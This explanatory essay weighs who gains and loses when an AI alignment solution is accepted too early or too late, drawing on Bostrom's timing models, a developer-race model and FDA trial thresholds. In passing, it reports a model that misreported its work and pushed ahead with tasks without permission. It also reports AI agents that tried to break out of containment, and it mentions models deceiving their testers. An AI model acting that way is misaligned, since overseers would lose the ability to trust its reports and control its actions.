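# Who bears the cost of accepting an AI alignment solution too early or too late

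## The two errors and the people they affect

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and the public intend. Developers train a modern language model on a vast quantity of human text, then reward some kinds of answer and action over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can only infer its goals from what it does. In a chatbot that drafts letters, a gap between intended and actual behaviour is a nuisance. Researchers worry about the same gap in a system more capable than people, which might pursue its own goals, hide that it was doing so and, in the worst case they discuss, cause human extinction.

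An alignment solution is a method that its proponents claim makes a very capable AI system reliably act as intended. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that whoever has solved the problem must be able to obtain a significant portion of the benefits of such systems. A method that made a system safe by making it useless would not count. This condition matters because holding back a useless system harms nobody.

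### What it means to accept a solution

Accepting an alignment solution means relying on it to deploy, or continue scaling, a system that would be dangerous if the solution failed. Public release is the familiar case, but a company also accepts a solution when it trains such a system further or gives it more autonomy by letting it run code or use outside services without a person approving each step.

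OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which a model is first researched in sealed-off computing environments, then given to employees for practical work, and finally released to outside customers, with a safety review before each move. During training, the company relies on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It relies more on alignment as the model gains access. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would also add a check during training by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.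 The definition does not specify who must find the risk acceptable.

OpenAI made decisions of both kinds that autumn. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after the company fixed flaws that its own AI agents had found while trying to break out. The restart was also a decision to accept a solution, although customers didn't see it.

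Keeping a model inside the company is less cautious than it sounds. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies had these fears. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

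### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether to accept an alignment solution has to do so without proof that it works. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that specialists disagree. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since today's models are not really superhuman. Tests cannot provide proof either. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, and that a sufficiently capable model may deceive its testers.

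The decision to accept an alignment solution can go wrong in two ways. Premature acceptance means accepting a solution that does not work well enough. Belated acceptance means holding back a solution that does, which delays its benefits. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* calls these errors false positives and false negatives, and argues that attempts to solve alignment should prefer false negatives, all else equal, because most outcomes cluster around total success and existential catastrophe. That advice concerns which research programmes to pursue. It needs more support when applied to deployment, because a false negative there harms people who would have benefited from the solution sooner.

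The errors also differ in what people can learn from them. Engineers built better submarines after early ones flooded and exploded. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity cannot mature the field of alignment this way. A government or company that has waited too long can accept a solution at any time, but it cannot bring back the people who died in the meantime.

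The table shows what each group would gain or lose under the usual arguments. Failure ranges from a limited accident to extinction. The groups overlap, since many people are old, ill and poor at once.

| Group | Accepted, and it works | Accepted, but it fails (premature acceptance) | Held back, though it works (belated acceptance) | Held back, and it would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors | Gain revenue, market position and influence | Lose money and reputation in a limited failure, their lives in a total one | Lose revenue during the delay, perhaps the lead as well | Lose early sales; keep their lives and avoid claims for damage |
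| Early users | Gain cheaper work and a head start | May lose data or money first in a limited failure; lose their lives in a total one | Lose months or years of use | Lose a short-lived convenience; avoid the harm |
| People who use no AI | Gain indirectly, through medicine or lower prices; some may lose work | Lose as much as users do, having gained less beforehand | Lose the indirect gains, probably without noticing | Keep what they have |
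| The seriously ill | Gain a cure, if it arrives in time | Lose the life they have left | May die before a treatment arrives | Lose no cure, since none was coming; keep their remaining time |
| The poor | Gain better health and income, if the benefits reach them | Lose their lives in a total failure; have few savings to recover from a limited one | Lose further years to poverty and preventable disease | Keep their lives, and stay poor for now |
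| The old | Gain healthy years, if therapies come soon | Lose fewer expected years than the young | May lose their only chance at longer life | Keep their remaining years |
| The young | Gain a long life in better conditions | Lose many decades | Lose little from a short delay, which most of them will outlive | Keep those decades and the chance of a safer launch |
| Future people | Gain a better world to be born into | Never exist, if the failure is total | Lose little from a delay of years | Keep the chance of existing |

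### Three questions inside one argument

Disputes about timing often run together how large each error's cost is, who bears it, and who decides.

The size of each error depends first on whose interests count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Utilitas* that, on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because an enormous number of people might live later. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, and on that view even a century's delay is a disaster for nearly everyone alive. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to the long-range calculation on other grounds, arguing that very distant effects are too uncertain to carry much weight and that hardly anyone would accept devastating costs over the coming decades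 for benefits spread over a billion years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers from a person-affecting standpoint who would be harmed by launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) too early or too late. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Other things equal, he argues, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and comfortable, because some of them may not live to see better odds and others have less to lose. This claim is about narrow self-interest, and Bostrom adds that people's stated wishes may differ, as when an old person would rather wait for a grandchild's sake. The mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, is nearing the age at which the argument favours haste, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerating AI under present circumstances abhorrent.

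Who has the standing to decide when to accept a solution is also a separate question from whether they choose well. A company could pick the best possible date without having the standing to pick it for people who never consented, and a government with full legal authority could still pick a terrible date. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) proposes licensing, so that a regulator could block a deployment that carries more risk than society will accept, and limits on how many actors can deploy AI unilaterally. OpenAI's safety reviews are internal. An advisory group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

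### Developers face the catastrophe too

An external cost is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Factory smoke is the textbook case, because neither the owner nor the customer pays for the harm to neighbours. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI firms, which capture the private gains from frontier development but do not price the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions to release and scale. Caution has the opposite problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive cost alone, while the safety benefit goes to society at large.

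A factory owner can live upwind of the pollution, but an AI developer can't move out of reach of the harm. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that winners and losers of the race alike face potential extinction or permanent disempowerment. Even so, the risk to themselves may not make developers careful, for reasons Tan (2025) explains in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

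In a simplified version of Tan's model, two developers race for a prize worth *G*, which goes to whoever deploys first. Deployment ends in ruin with probability *p*, in which case each developer loses *D*. The first to deploy expects *G* − *pD*. The second gets no prize but suffers the same ruin, so it expects −*pD*. Going first is therefore better by *G*, however large *D* is, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. When *pD* exceeds *G*, even the winner expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed, yet each developer still does better by going first. A planner acting for both developers would subtract 2*pD* from the prize and stop sooner. This calculation leaves out the other eight billion people, so the gap between the developers' incentives and everyone's interests is wider still.

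The result holds only if the rival is about to deploy anyway, at the same risk, and second place is worth almost nothing. If waiting let a more careful developer go first, *p* would differ between the two cases and *D* would matter again. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to start racing at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the misalignment risk outweighs the first mover's advantage. Personal exposure to the risk may therefore restrain developers before a race but not during one.

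The imbalance in the usual claim must therefore lie in shares of the benefit and control over the choice, not in exposure to the danger alone. Häggström's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a model. Altman shares the danger, and has spoken of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, but he makes the decision and has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

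### Before and after the outcome

Whether a risk falls evenly depends on when one looks. One can judge a choice *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what each person ends up with.

Häggström supposes a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, or 8,000 expected deaths. *Ex ante*, each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, and many would accept that risk for a useful product. *Ex post*, either nobody dies or everybody does, so the death toll is never 8,000. Häggström takes the calculation seriously but would not base a prohibition on it alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses is a disputed method.

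Accepting a solution too late affects people unequally. Before the outcome is known, delay worsens almost everyone's prospects somewhat, and those of the old and the ill more. Afterwards, some people have died waiting and the rest receive the treatment. If accepting a solution too early causes a total catastrophe, the deaths are spread more equally, though that is no reason to prefer this error. Someone who objects that early acceptance is *unfair* therefore has to point to something other than the pattern of deaths, such as who gained beforehand or who made the choice.

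### Victims with and without names

After an accident, investigators can list the dead and journalists can name the product. When a patient dies because nobody developed a cure, the death certificate lists the disease as the cause, and nobody can say which patients a cure would have saved. Economists distinguish identified victims from statistical victims, who are known only as a number in a population.

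Bostrom puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000 a day. Each day of delay would cause at most that many deaths, since even a working system would not prevent every death, and medicine may advance without it. If a treatment reaches hospitals ten years after the system is launched, launching one year late harms the people who would have received it in the tenth year. Many of them are not ill yet, and many of today's dying patients would die on either schedule.

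This difference in visibility should push officials towards accepting a solution too late, because the public blames them for accidents but rarely for delays. Developers may be biased towards accepting one too early, because they immediately see their own losses from waiting in revenue and market share. Accepting a solution too early can also leave no visible victims. Extinction would leave nobody to identify them, and a dangerous release that happens to go well harms no one, so a series of lucky releases is hard to distinguish from a series of safe ones.

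### The usual claim as a hypothesis

The usual claim is that accepting an alignment solution too early puts everyone at risk while developers and early users gain, and that accepting one too late harms the sick and the poor most. These are separate claims, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. *Premature acceptance endangers everyone.* Incident reports show whom the failures of existing systems reach. For a total catastrophe there is no record to consult, only formal models and expert judgement.
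2. *Developers and early users take an outsized share of the gains.* Company accounts, prices and usage data bear on this, and liability law and insurance contracts show who would pay for a failure. The proposition weakens if most of the value reaches the wider public.
3. *Developers control the choice.* The evidence lies in statutes, in company rules and in the record of who ordered or lifted each pause.
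4. *Belated acceptance costs the seriously ill the most.* Timing models give the conditions under which this holds, and the history of delayed medicines gives actual cases. It fails for patients whom no cure could have reached in time.
5. *It also costs the poor the most.* Here the test is how quickly past treatments reached poor countries. If the poor would have waited decades after launch anyway, cost and distribution may have harmed them more than the launch date did.

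Surveys provide only indirect evidence about all five. They record how much risk people say they would accept and whom they want to decide, but an old respondent who asks for delay may be thinking of a grandchild rather than themselves.

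## What timing models say about who gains from early or late acceptance

How much a person loses from late acceptance depends on what a working system would give them and whether they live to see it. Bostrom has modeled this by weighing the danger of launching superintelligence on a given date against the danger of dying before then. In his models, launching means accepting whatever alignment solution exists on that date.

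His comparison with risky surgery is a reply to writers who have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette is unharmed, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses a bypass may have only months to live. One weakness of the surgery comparison is that an operation risks only the patient's life, while a launch would risk the lives of healthy people as well as sick ones. Häggström's complaint that nobody has asked the healthy is about consent, which calculating life expectancy cannot settle.

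### The break-even risk

The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people alive today at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That chance is about 0.07%, and people who faced it indefinitely would live about 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

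(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The two sides are equal when *x* is about 97%. More generally, a launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀).

In this formula, *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is their yearly chance of death after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch, so a year with weight 2 counts as much as two years with weight 1. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and equal weights, the formula gives 97% again.

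If life also became twice as good, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. If people gained only 20 years of life, of no better quality than now, it would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends mostly on the assumption that medicine ends ageing. The 33% figure is more relevant for someone who expects better cancer drugs but no end to ageing.

### Waiting for a safer system

In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. The table shows the wait that gives the average person the longest expected life. The last column, derived from the formula in his appendix, shows how far the risk must fall before a launch is worthwhile.

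| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Launch once risk is at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once | 97% |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
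| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms it.)

With a starting risk of 50%, it is best for the average person to launch at once if safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, to wait more than nine years if it removes 10%, and to wait less than two years if it removes 90%. Waiting isn't worthwhile when progress is slow, because people die faster than the launch gets safer, and the wait can be short when progress is fast. Long waits are best only when the rate of progress is intermediate and the starting risk is high.

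When safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, the average person does best by accepting an alignment solution that still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. This is "optimal" in these models only in the sense that another year of waiting would lose more expected life than it saved.

The best launch date also depends on how much people value future years. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, the best wait was 9.4 years. A person who values each future year 3% less than the one before should wait 11.3 years, because distant centuries then count for little. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom then adds diminishing returns to extra life, because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. This raises the wait to 8.4 years. When progress is only 1% a year, the best choice is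 at first to launch at once, and the same three changes move it to a 29-year wait, back to launching at once, and then to a 4.4-year wait. So when safety work is slow, a modest change in preferences can move the best date by decades.

A steady rate of progress is unrealistic. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. In one scenario, such a system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work removes 5% of it a year until the system arrives. The yearly rate then jumps to 70% for about four months and runs at 25% for another year before it slows. The best pause before launch in this scenario is 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then slowing down before deployment, but this advice depends on the rates, which are guesses. A person with a 6% yearly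 chance of death would have about an 8% chance of dying during such a pause, which is significant but much lower than their chance of dying during a ten-year wait.

If tests will provide new evidence, nobody has to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly and moderately dangerous ones often pass. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Good tests can therefore help both people who are waiting and people who fear a launch, provided that whoever runs the tests acts on the results.

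### The same date, too early and too late

These averages hide the disagreement between people, which a simplified version of the model makes visible. Let *r* be the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year, *m* a person's yearly chance of death, and *P* the present risk of a launch. By waiting a year, the person gains about *r* × *P* in the chance that the launch succeeds. Against this stands *m* × (1 − *P*), the chance of dying during the year when a launch would have gone well. The gain and the loss are equal when

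*P* = *m* / (*m* + *r*),

so waiting pays until the risk has fallen to that level. The next table sets *r* at 10%.

| Person | Yearly chance of death | Should accept once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a terminal illness | 50% | 83% | None |
| Someone in their early eighties | 6% | 37.5% | 2.7 years |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 20% | 8.7 years |
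| Young adult | 0.1% | About 1% | 37 years |

A launch at a risk of 20% comes six years too late for the person in their eighties and nearly 30 years too early for the young adult. Whether acceptance is premature or belated therefore depends on the person as well as the date.

The simplification leaves out much, especially the value of the years before the launch. It treats them only as time in which one might die, as if life after the launch were endless and present life worth nothing in comparison. Bostrom's full formula, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), subtracts the mortality that remains after a success. The threshold for the person in their eighties stays at about 37%, but the young adult's drops from about 1% to 0.3%, because present life is already long and fairly safe. The threshold also depends on how many years a successful launch would add. If it gave the average person 20 extra years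 rather than 1,360, that person should wait until the risk was below 7%, not 20%.

Both versions assume a constant chance of death, which is most misleading for the young. A 20-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.07% appears to gain nothing from a launch because the formula ignores how their risk will rise with age. With that rise included, they would want to accept sooner than the 37 years in the table, though still much later than their grandparents. The rule also ignores failures that fall short of killing everyone and those that are worse than death.

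### The old, the sick and the poor

The arithmetic directly supports the claim about the old and the sick. For the poor, Bostrom argues mainly that they have less to lose. This barely affects the date in the models without discounting, because 1,400 years of life outweigh any difference in comfort. It matters more once people discount the future. With a 3% discount rate and safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, his formula gives a threshold of 15% for someone whose life would become longer but no better, 25% if it would become twice as good, and 32% if it would become ten times as good. A comfortable professional would be closer to the 15% threshold, and a family short of food closer to 32%.

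Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer, but Bostrom finds that this only narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The difference is smaller for the average remaining years of people now alive, but people in poor countries still have fewer years left. Bostrom cites demographic work for this but doesn't say how large the remaining gap is. The average also covers people in very different situations. For example, a healthy 20-year-old in a poor country has a reason to hurry because of poverty, but is also young enough to have a reason to wait.

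A planner who adds up everyone's expected years would treat a year gained by a banker the same as a year gained by a farm labourer. Prioritarian weighting counts the labourer's gain for more because the labourer is worse off. The worst-off people tend to have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving them more weight makes the best launch date for society earlier. Bostrom argues that the date shifts in this direction but does not calculate how far.

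### How to count a short life

The best date also depends on how age affects who counts as badly off, and Bostrom considers several ways to decide this. If people with few years left count as worse off, the old get extra weight and the best date moves even earlier, whereas counting people who have lived few years as worse off gives the young extra weight and moves it later. He rejects this second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived less.

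He finds it more plausible to count a person's whole lifespan, including the years already lived. By that measure, people now around 80 have the shortest lifespans in rich countries, since centenarians have already outlived the average and today's children can expect decades of medical progress. This again favours an earlier launch. High infant mortality complicates the pattern in poor countries, and he does not settle the overall effect.

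The "full cup" view reverses the result. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but years beyond that add little. A life of 1,400 years is then worth not much more than one of 70, so success is worth less. The young have the most at stake because an early launch could kill them before they reach 70, while the old have already lived those years. The best launch date becomes significantly later.

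Bostrom replies that the view confuses old age with the frailty, pain and loneliness that now come with it. If medicine restored an 80-year-old to full health among friends who had also recovered, another decade would be worth having. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

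That is good evidence that very old and ill people want to go on living, but it is a problem for another part of the argument. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for perfect health values a year of illness at no less than eleven-twelfths of a healthy one, and so does not have "less to lose" in a gamble with death. The case for haste among the sick therefore rests on how soon they will die, not on how bad their lives are.

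### Growth without longer lives

Longer life also has a large effect on the results of an economic model, Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. An illustrative yearly risk of 1% adds up to 33% over 40 years. In Bostrom's own model, the risk comes only once, at launch, and falls if people wait.

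How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. A second car adds less to a rich person's life than reliable meals add to a poor person's, but extinction would kill them both. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, people who are already rich should accept very little danger for more growth. Hall and Jones (2007) used similar reasoning to explain why societies spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer.

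Once Jones allows the AI to reduce mortality as well, the total risk worth tolerating rises greatly. The two models therefore differ in who has reason to hurry. If AI brings only growth, the poor have the best reason and the well-off have little, but if it brings cures, rich people who are old or ill have a strong reason too. An argument for early acceptance that starts with dying patients and ends with forecasts of economic growth has therefore changed which people would benefit.

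### Counting people who do not yet exist

The calculations so far count only people alive today. The 2003 calculation in *Utilitas* also includes later generations. One per cent of a billion-year future is 10 million years. People who die during the delay hardly affect the total, because later generations take their place.

The simplified rule still works on this view, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that some other disaster ends civilisation before the launch. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), which Bostrom mentions, weighs this danger against the risk from AI. If the yearly chance of another disaster were one in 10,000, and safety work removed 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, nobody should accept an alignment solution until the AI risk had fallen to about 0.1%. The person in their eighties and the young adult now get the same answer, because it doesn't depend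 on whether either of them survives.

Even a small concern for future people delays the launch considerably. In a comment on Bostrom's paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The main table no longer contained any immediate launches.

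That 10% is an average, and the loss would fall very unevenly. About half of people with a 6% yearly chance of death would die during the 11 years, compared with about one in a hundred of those with a 0.1% chance. A delay for the sake of future generations is largely a sacrifice by the old and the sick, even when everyone agrees to it.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that very distant effects are too uncertain to carry much weight. This objection is strong against claims about life in a million years. It is weaker against extinction because, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion notes, we can predict that a country will have no citizens if everybody is dead. The reader's 10% test requires only that people care somewhat about those who come after them, not that the future last a billion years.

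Participants disagree about whether people do care about what follows them. Another participant points to falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in plain terms did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Those who think people do care point to nuclear waste rules designed to last for centuries. Bostrom's main results assume that people are indifferent to what follows them, but neither side shows this. He regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth examining on its own, and says he would not endorse it as the whole truth.

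### Wishes, other cures and the 97%

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the models leave out most of what people want. He says people want their children to have happy lives, they do not want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agrees that people have these wishes, but replies that concern for their children favours a later launch and concern for their parents favours an earlier one, so the two might roughly cancel. He thinks the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not written. He also suggests that AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better than anyone does now.

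In his reply about families, he assumes that the two concerns are about equally strong but gives no evidence. Setting aside the wish for the world to continue is a larger omission. Existing people have this wish, so even an analysis confined to their interests would have to include it if satisfying their preferences counts as a benefit.

Kulveit also objects that the patient in the surgery comparison has no say, because a planner works out the best date for them. Bostrom answers that one can work out how a choice would affect various interests without saying who should make it. That describes the models fairly, and it limits what a company or government can conclude from them.

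The case for haste is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to avoid dying of old age within a few decades, and several readers doubt that it is. The paper does consider a medical breakthrough that arrives without superintelligence. If people's yearly chance of death fell to 0.07% before the launch, they would have less reason for haste. In a scenario where the dangerous system already exists and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause would grow from 6.3 to 18 years, and to 34 years for people with a lower discount rate. But one critic notes that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, so this calculation does not affect the main results.

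According to a reply in the thread, probably his, progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but such progress has been slow. Specialised AI might speed it up. A therapy that arrived without superintelligence would most help the people whom late acceptance would otherwise harm most, and would bring the interests of old and young closer together.

Critics have quoted the 97% as though Bostrom thought such a risk acceptable. He says this reading would be highly misleading, since the figure marks only the point at which life expectancy stops rising in a model without risk aversion, discounting or concern for distribution. However, his own table of these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes that reading more likely. One critic notes that the simple model gives the same score to a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a plan that certainly kills 97%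 of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Bostrom replies by appealing to two moral considerations outside the model: killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

Bostrom also worries that a launch might never come if the people who decide on it are always neither very old nor very sick. Waiting for decades would suit them, and by the time they had grown old, a new group of healthy people might have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. Each group would have acted sensibly from its own point of view. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

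### Whether the benefits arrive

Bostrom's models assume that a successful launch lowers mortality for everyone. The result for the poor depends on this assumption, which the tables do not test. Bostrom says citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, but he treats the question of who benefits as outside the paper's scope.

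If a person gets no benefit, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and that person's break-even risk is zero. Even a small chance of benefiting raises the break-even risk sharply, because the assumed benefit is so large. Someone with a 1% chance of living 1,400 years and a 99% chance of living 40 would break even at a risk of 25%. One reader of the LessWrong version imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires receive the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by between four and five hours. The break-even risk for the average person would be about one in 78,000, but for everyone except the billionaires, any risk would be a loss.

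Another reader suggests an outcome worse than exclusion, in which powerful people align the AI to themselves and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The models omit this outcome because a launch in them either succeeds for everyone or kills everyone. If this is a serious possibility, people without power have more to lose from a launch than the tables show, even if they own little now.

Late delivery is the more ordinary danger. In a group of people with a 2.5% yearly chance of death, about one in 40 would die during a one-year delay in the launch. If the launch comes on time but the treatment takes 20 years to reach them, about 40% die before it does.

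## What medical history shows about the cost of delay to the sick and the poor

Medicine is a good test of whether late acceptance harms the sick and the poor most, because drug regulators have for decades faced the same risks of accepting something too early or too late. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. Statisticians call approving a useless or harmful drug a Type I error and rejecting a drug that works a Type II error. Approving a working drug slowly is also a Type II error for people who die waiting for it.

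Approving an ineffective drug hurts the patients who take it, since they suffer side effects for nothing and may pass up a better treatment. Rejecting an effective one hurts people with the disease, including some who will only fall ill later. Companies and officials have their own reasons to fear one error more. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, write that people dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than shareholders do, since shareholders would have to pay for wrongful-death lawsuits. Officials fear a bad approval more because the victims of a bad rejection lie in what *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, calls an "invisible graveyard".

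### Putting a price on each error

A drug trial conventionally allows a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the convention to quality control in manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product costs much less than it does in medicine. They worked out which threshold would do patients the least harm, and published the final version with a third author as Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*

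Their model trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or the existing treatment to another *n*. The drug either has a modest benefit or has none and causes side effects, and before the trial the chances are even. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease, *c*₁ the harm to one patient from taking a useless drug, and *c*₂ the harm to one patient from going without a drug that works. The chance of approving a useless drug is *α*, and the chance of rejecting a good one is *β*. The expected harm is then

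½ (*αNc*₁ + *nc*₁) + ½ (*βNc*₂ + *γnNc*₂).

The first bracket applies if the drug is useless. It adds the harm to patients who took the drug in the trial to the harm to future patients if the drug is wrongly approved. The second bracket applies if the drug works. It adds the harm of wrongly rejecting the drug to the harm of waiting, because everyone with the disease waits longer when the trial is larger. The harm of waiting depends on *γ*, which the authors set at 0.00004, so each extra thousand patients per group adds 4% of the harm of rejecting the drug outright.

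The harm scores come from American health statistics for 2010 and run from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the average adverse effect of medical treatment 0.07. For patients with pancreatic cancer, going without a good drug is therefore about ten times as bad as taking a useless one, while for patients with prostate cancer it is slightly less bad. The table gives some of the 2015 results.

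| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

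In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

A threshold of 27.9% is better for these patients than the usual 2.5%. With 1,027 patients per group, the trial would reject 19% of the drugs that work under the usual threshold, but only 1.2% under the looser one. About 22% of the drugs approved under the looser threshold would be useless, compared with 3% under the usual one. A dying patient has good reason to accept that trade-off, but someone with diabetes does not. *A Deadly Caution* calls the FDA far too conservative, yet in the paper it praises, the standard threshold is too lax for diabetes and prostate cancer.

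The score for HIV depends on the year, because patients have less reason to risk a new treatment once a decent one exists. By 2010 good treatment existed, so HIV scored only 0.10 and the best threshold was close to the standard one. In 1987, when the disease killed nearly everyone who developed AIDS, its score would have been far higher.

The results also depend on the assumption that, before the trial, a drug is as likely to work as not. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best error threshold from 27.9% to 51.2%. The model also gives every useless drug the same average side effects, which leaves out the rare drug whose side effects are much worse.

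The FDA has recently loosened its rules, though not in the way this model would suggest. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency would normally accept one good trial with supporting evidence, where it had historically relied on two. Requiring two trials lets through 6 of every 10,000 useless drugs, and requiring one lets through 250. In the model, the best rate for prostate cancer, a milder disease, is about 120 in 10,000, so two trials are too strict even for that disease, and one trial alone is somewhat too lax.

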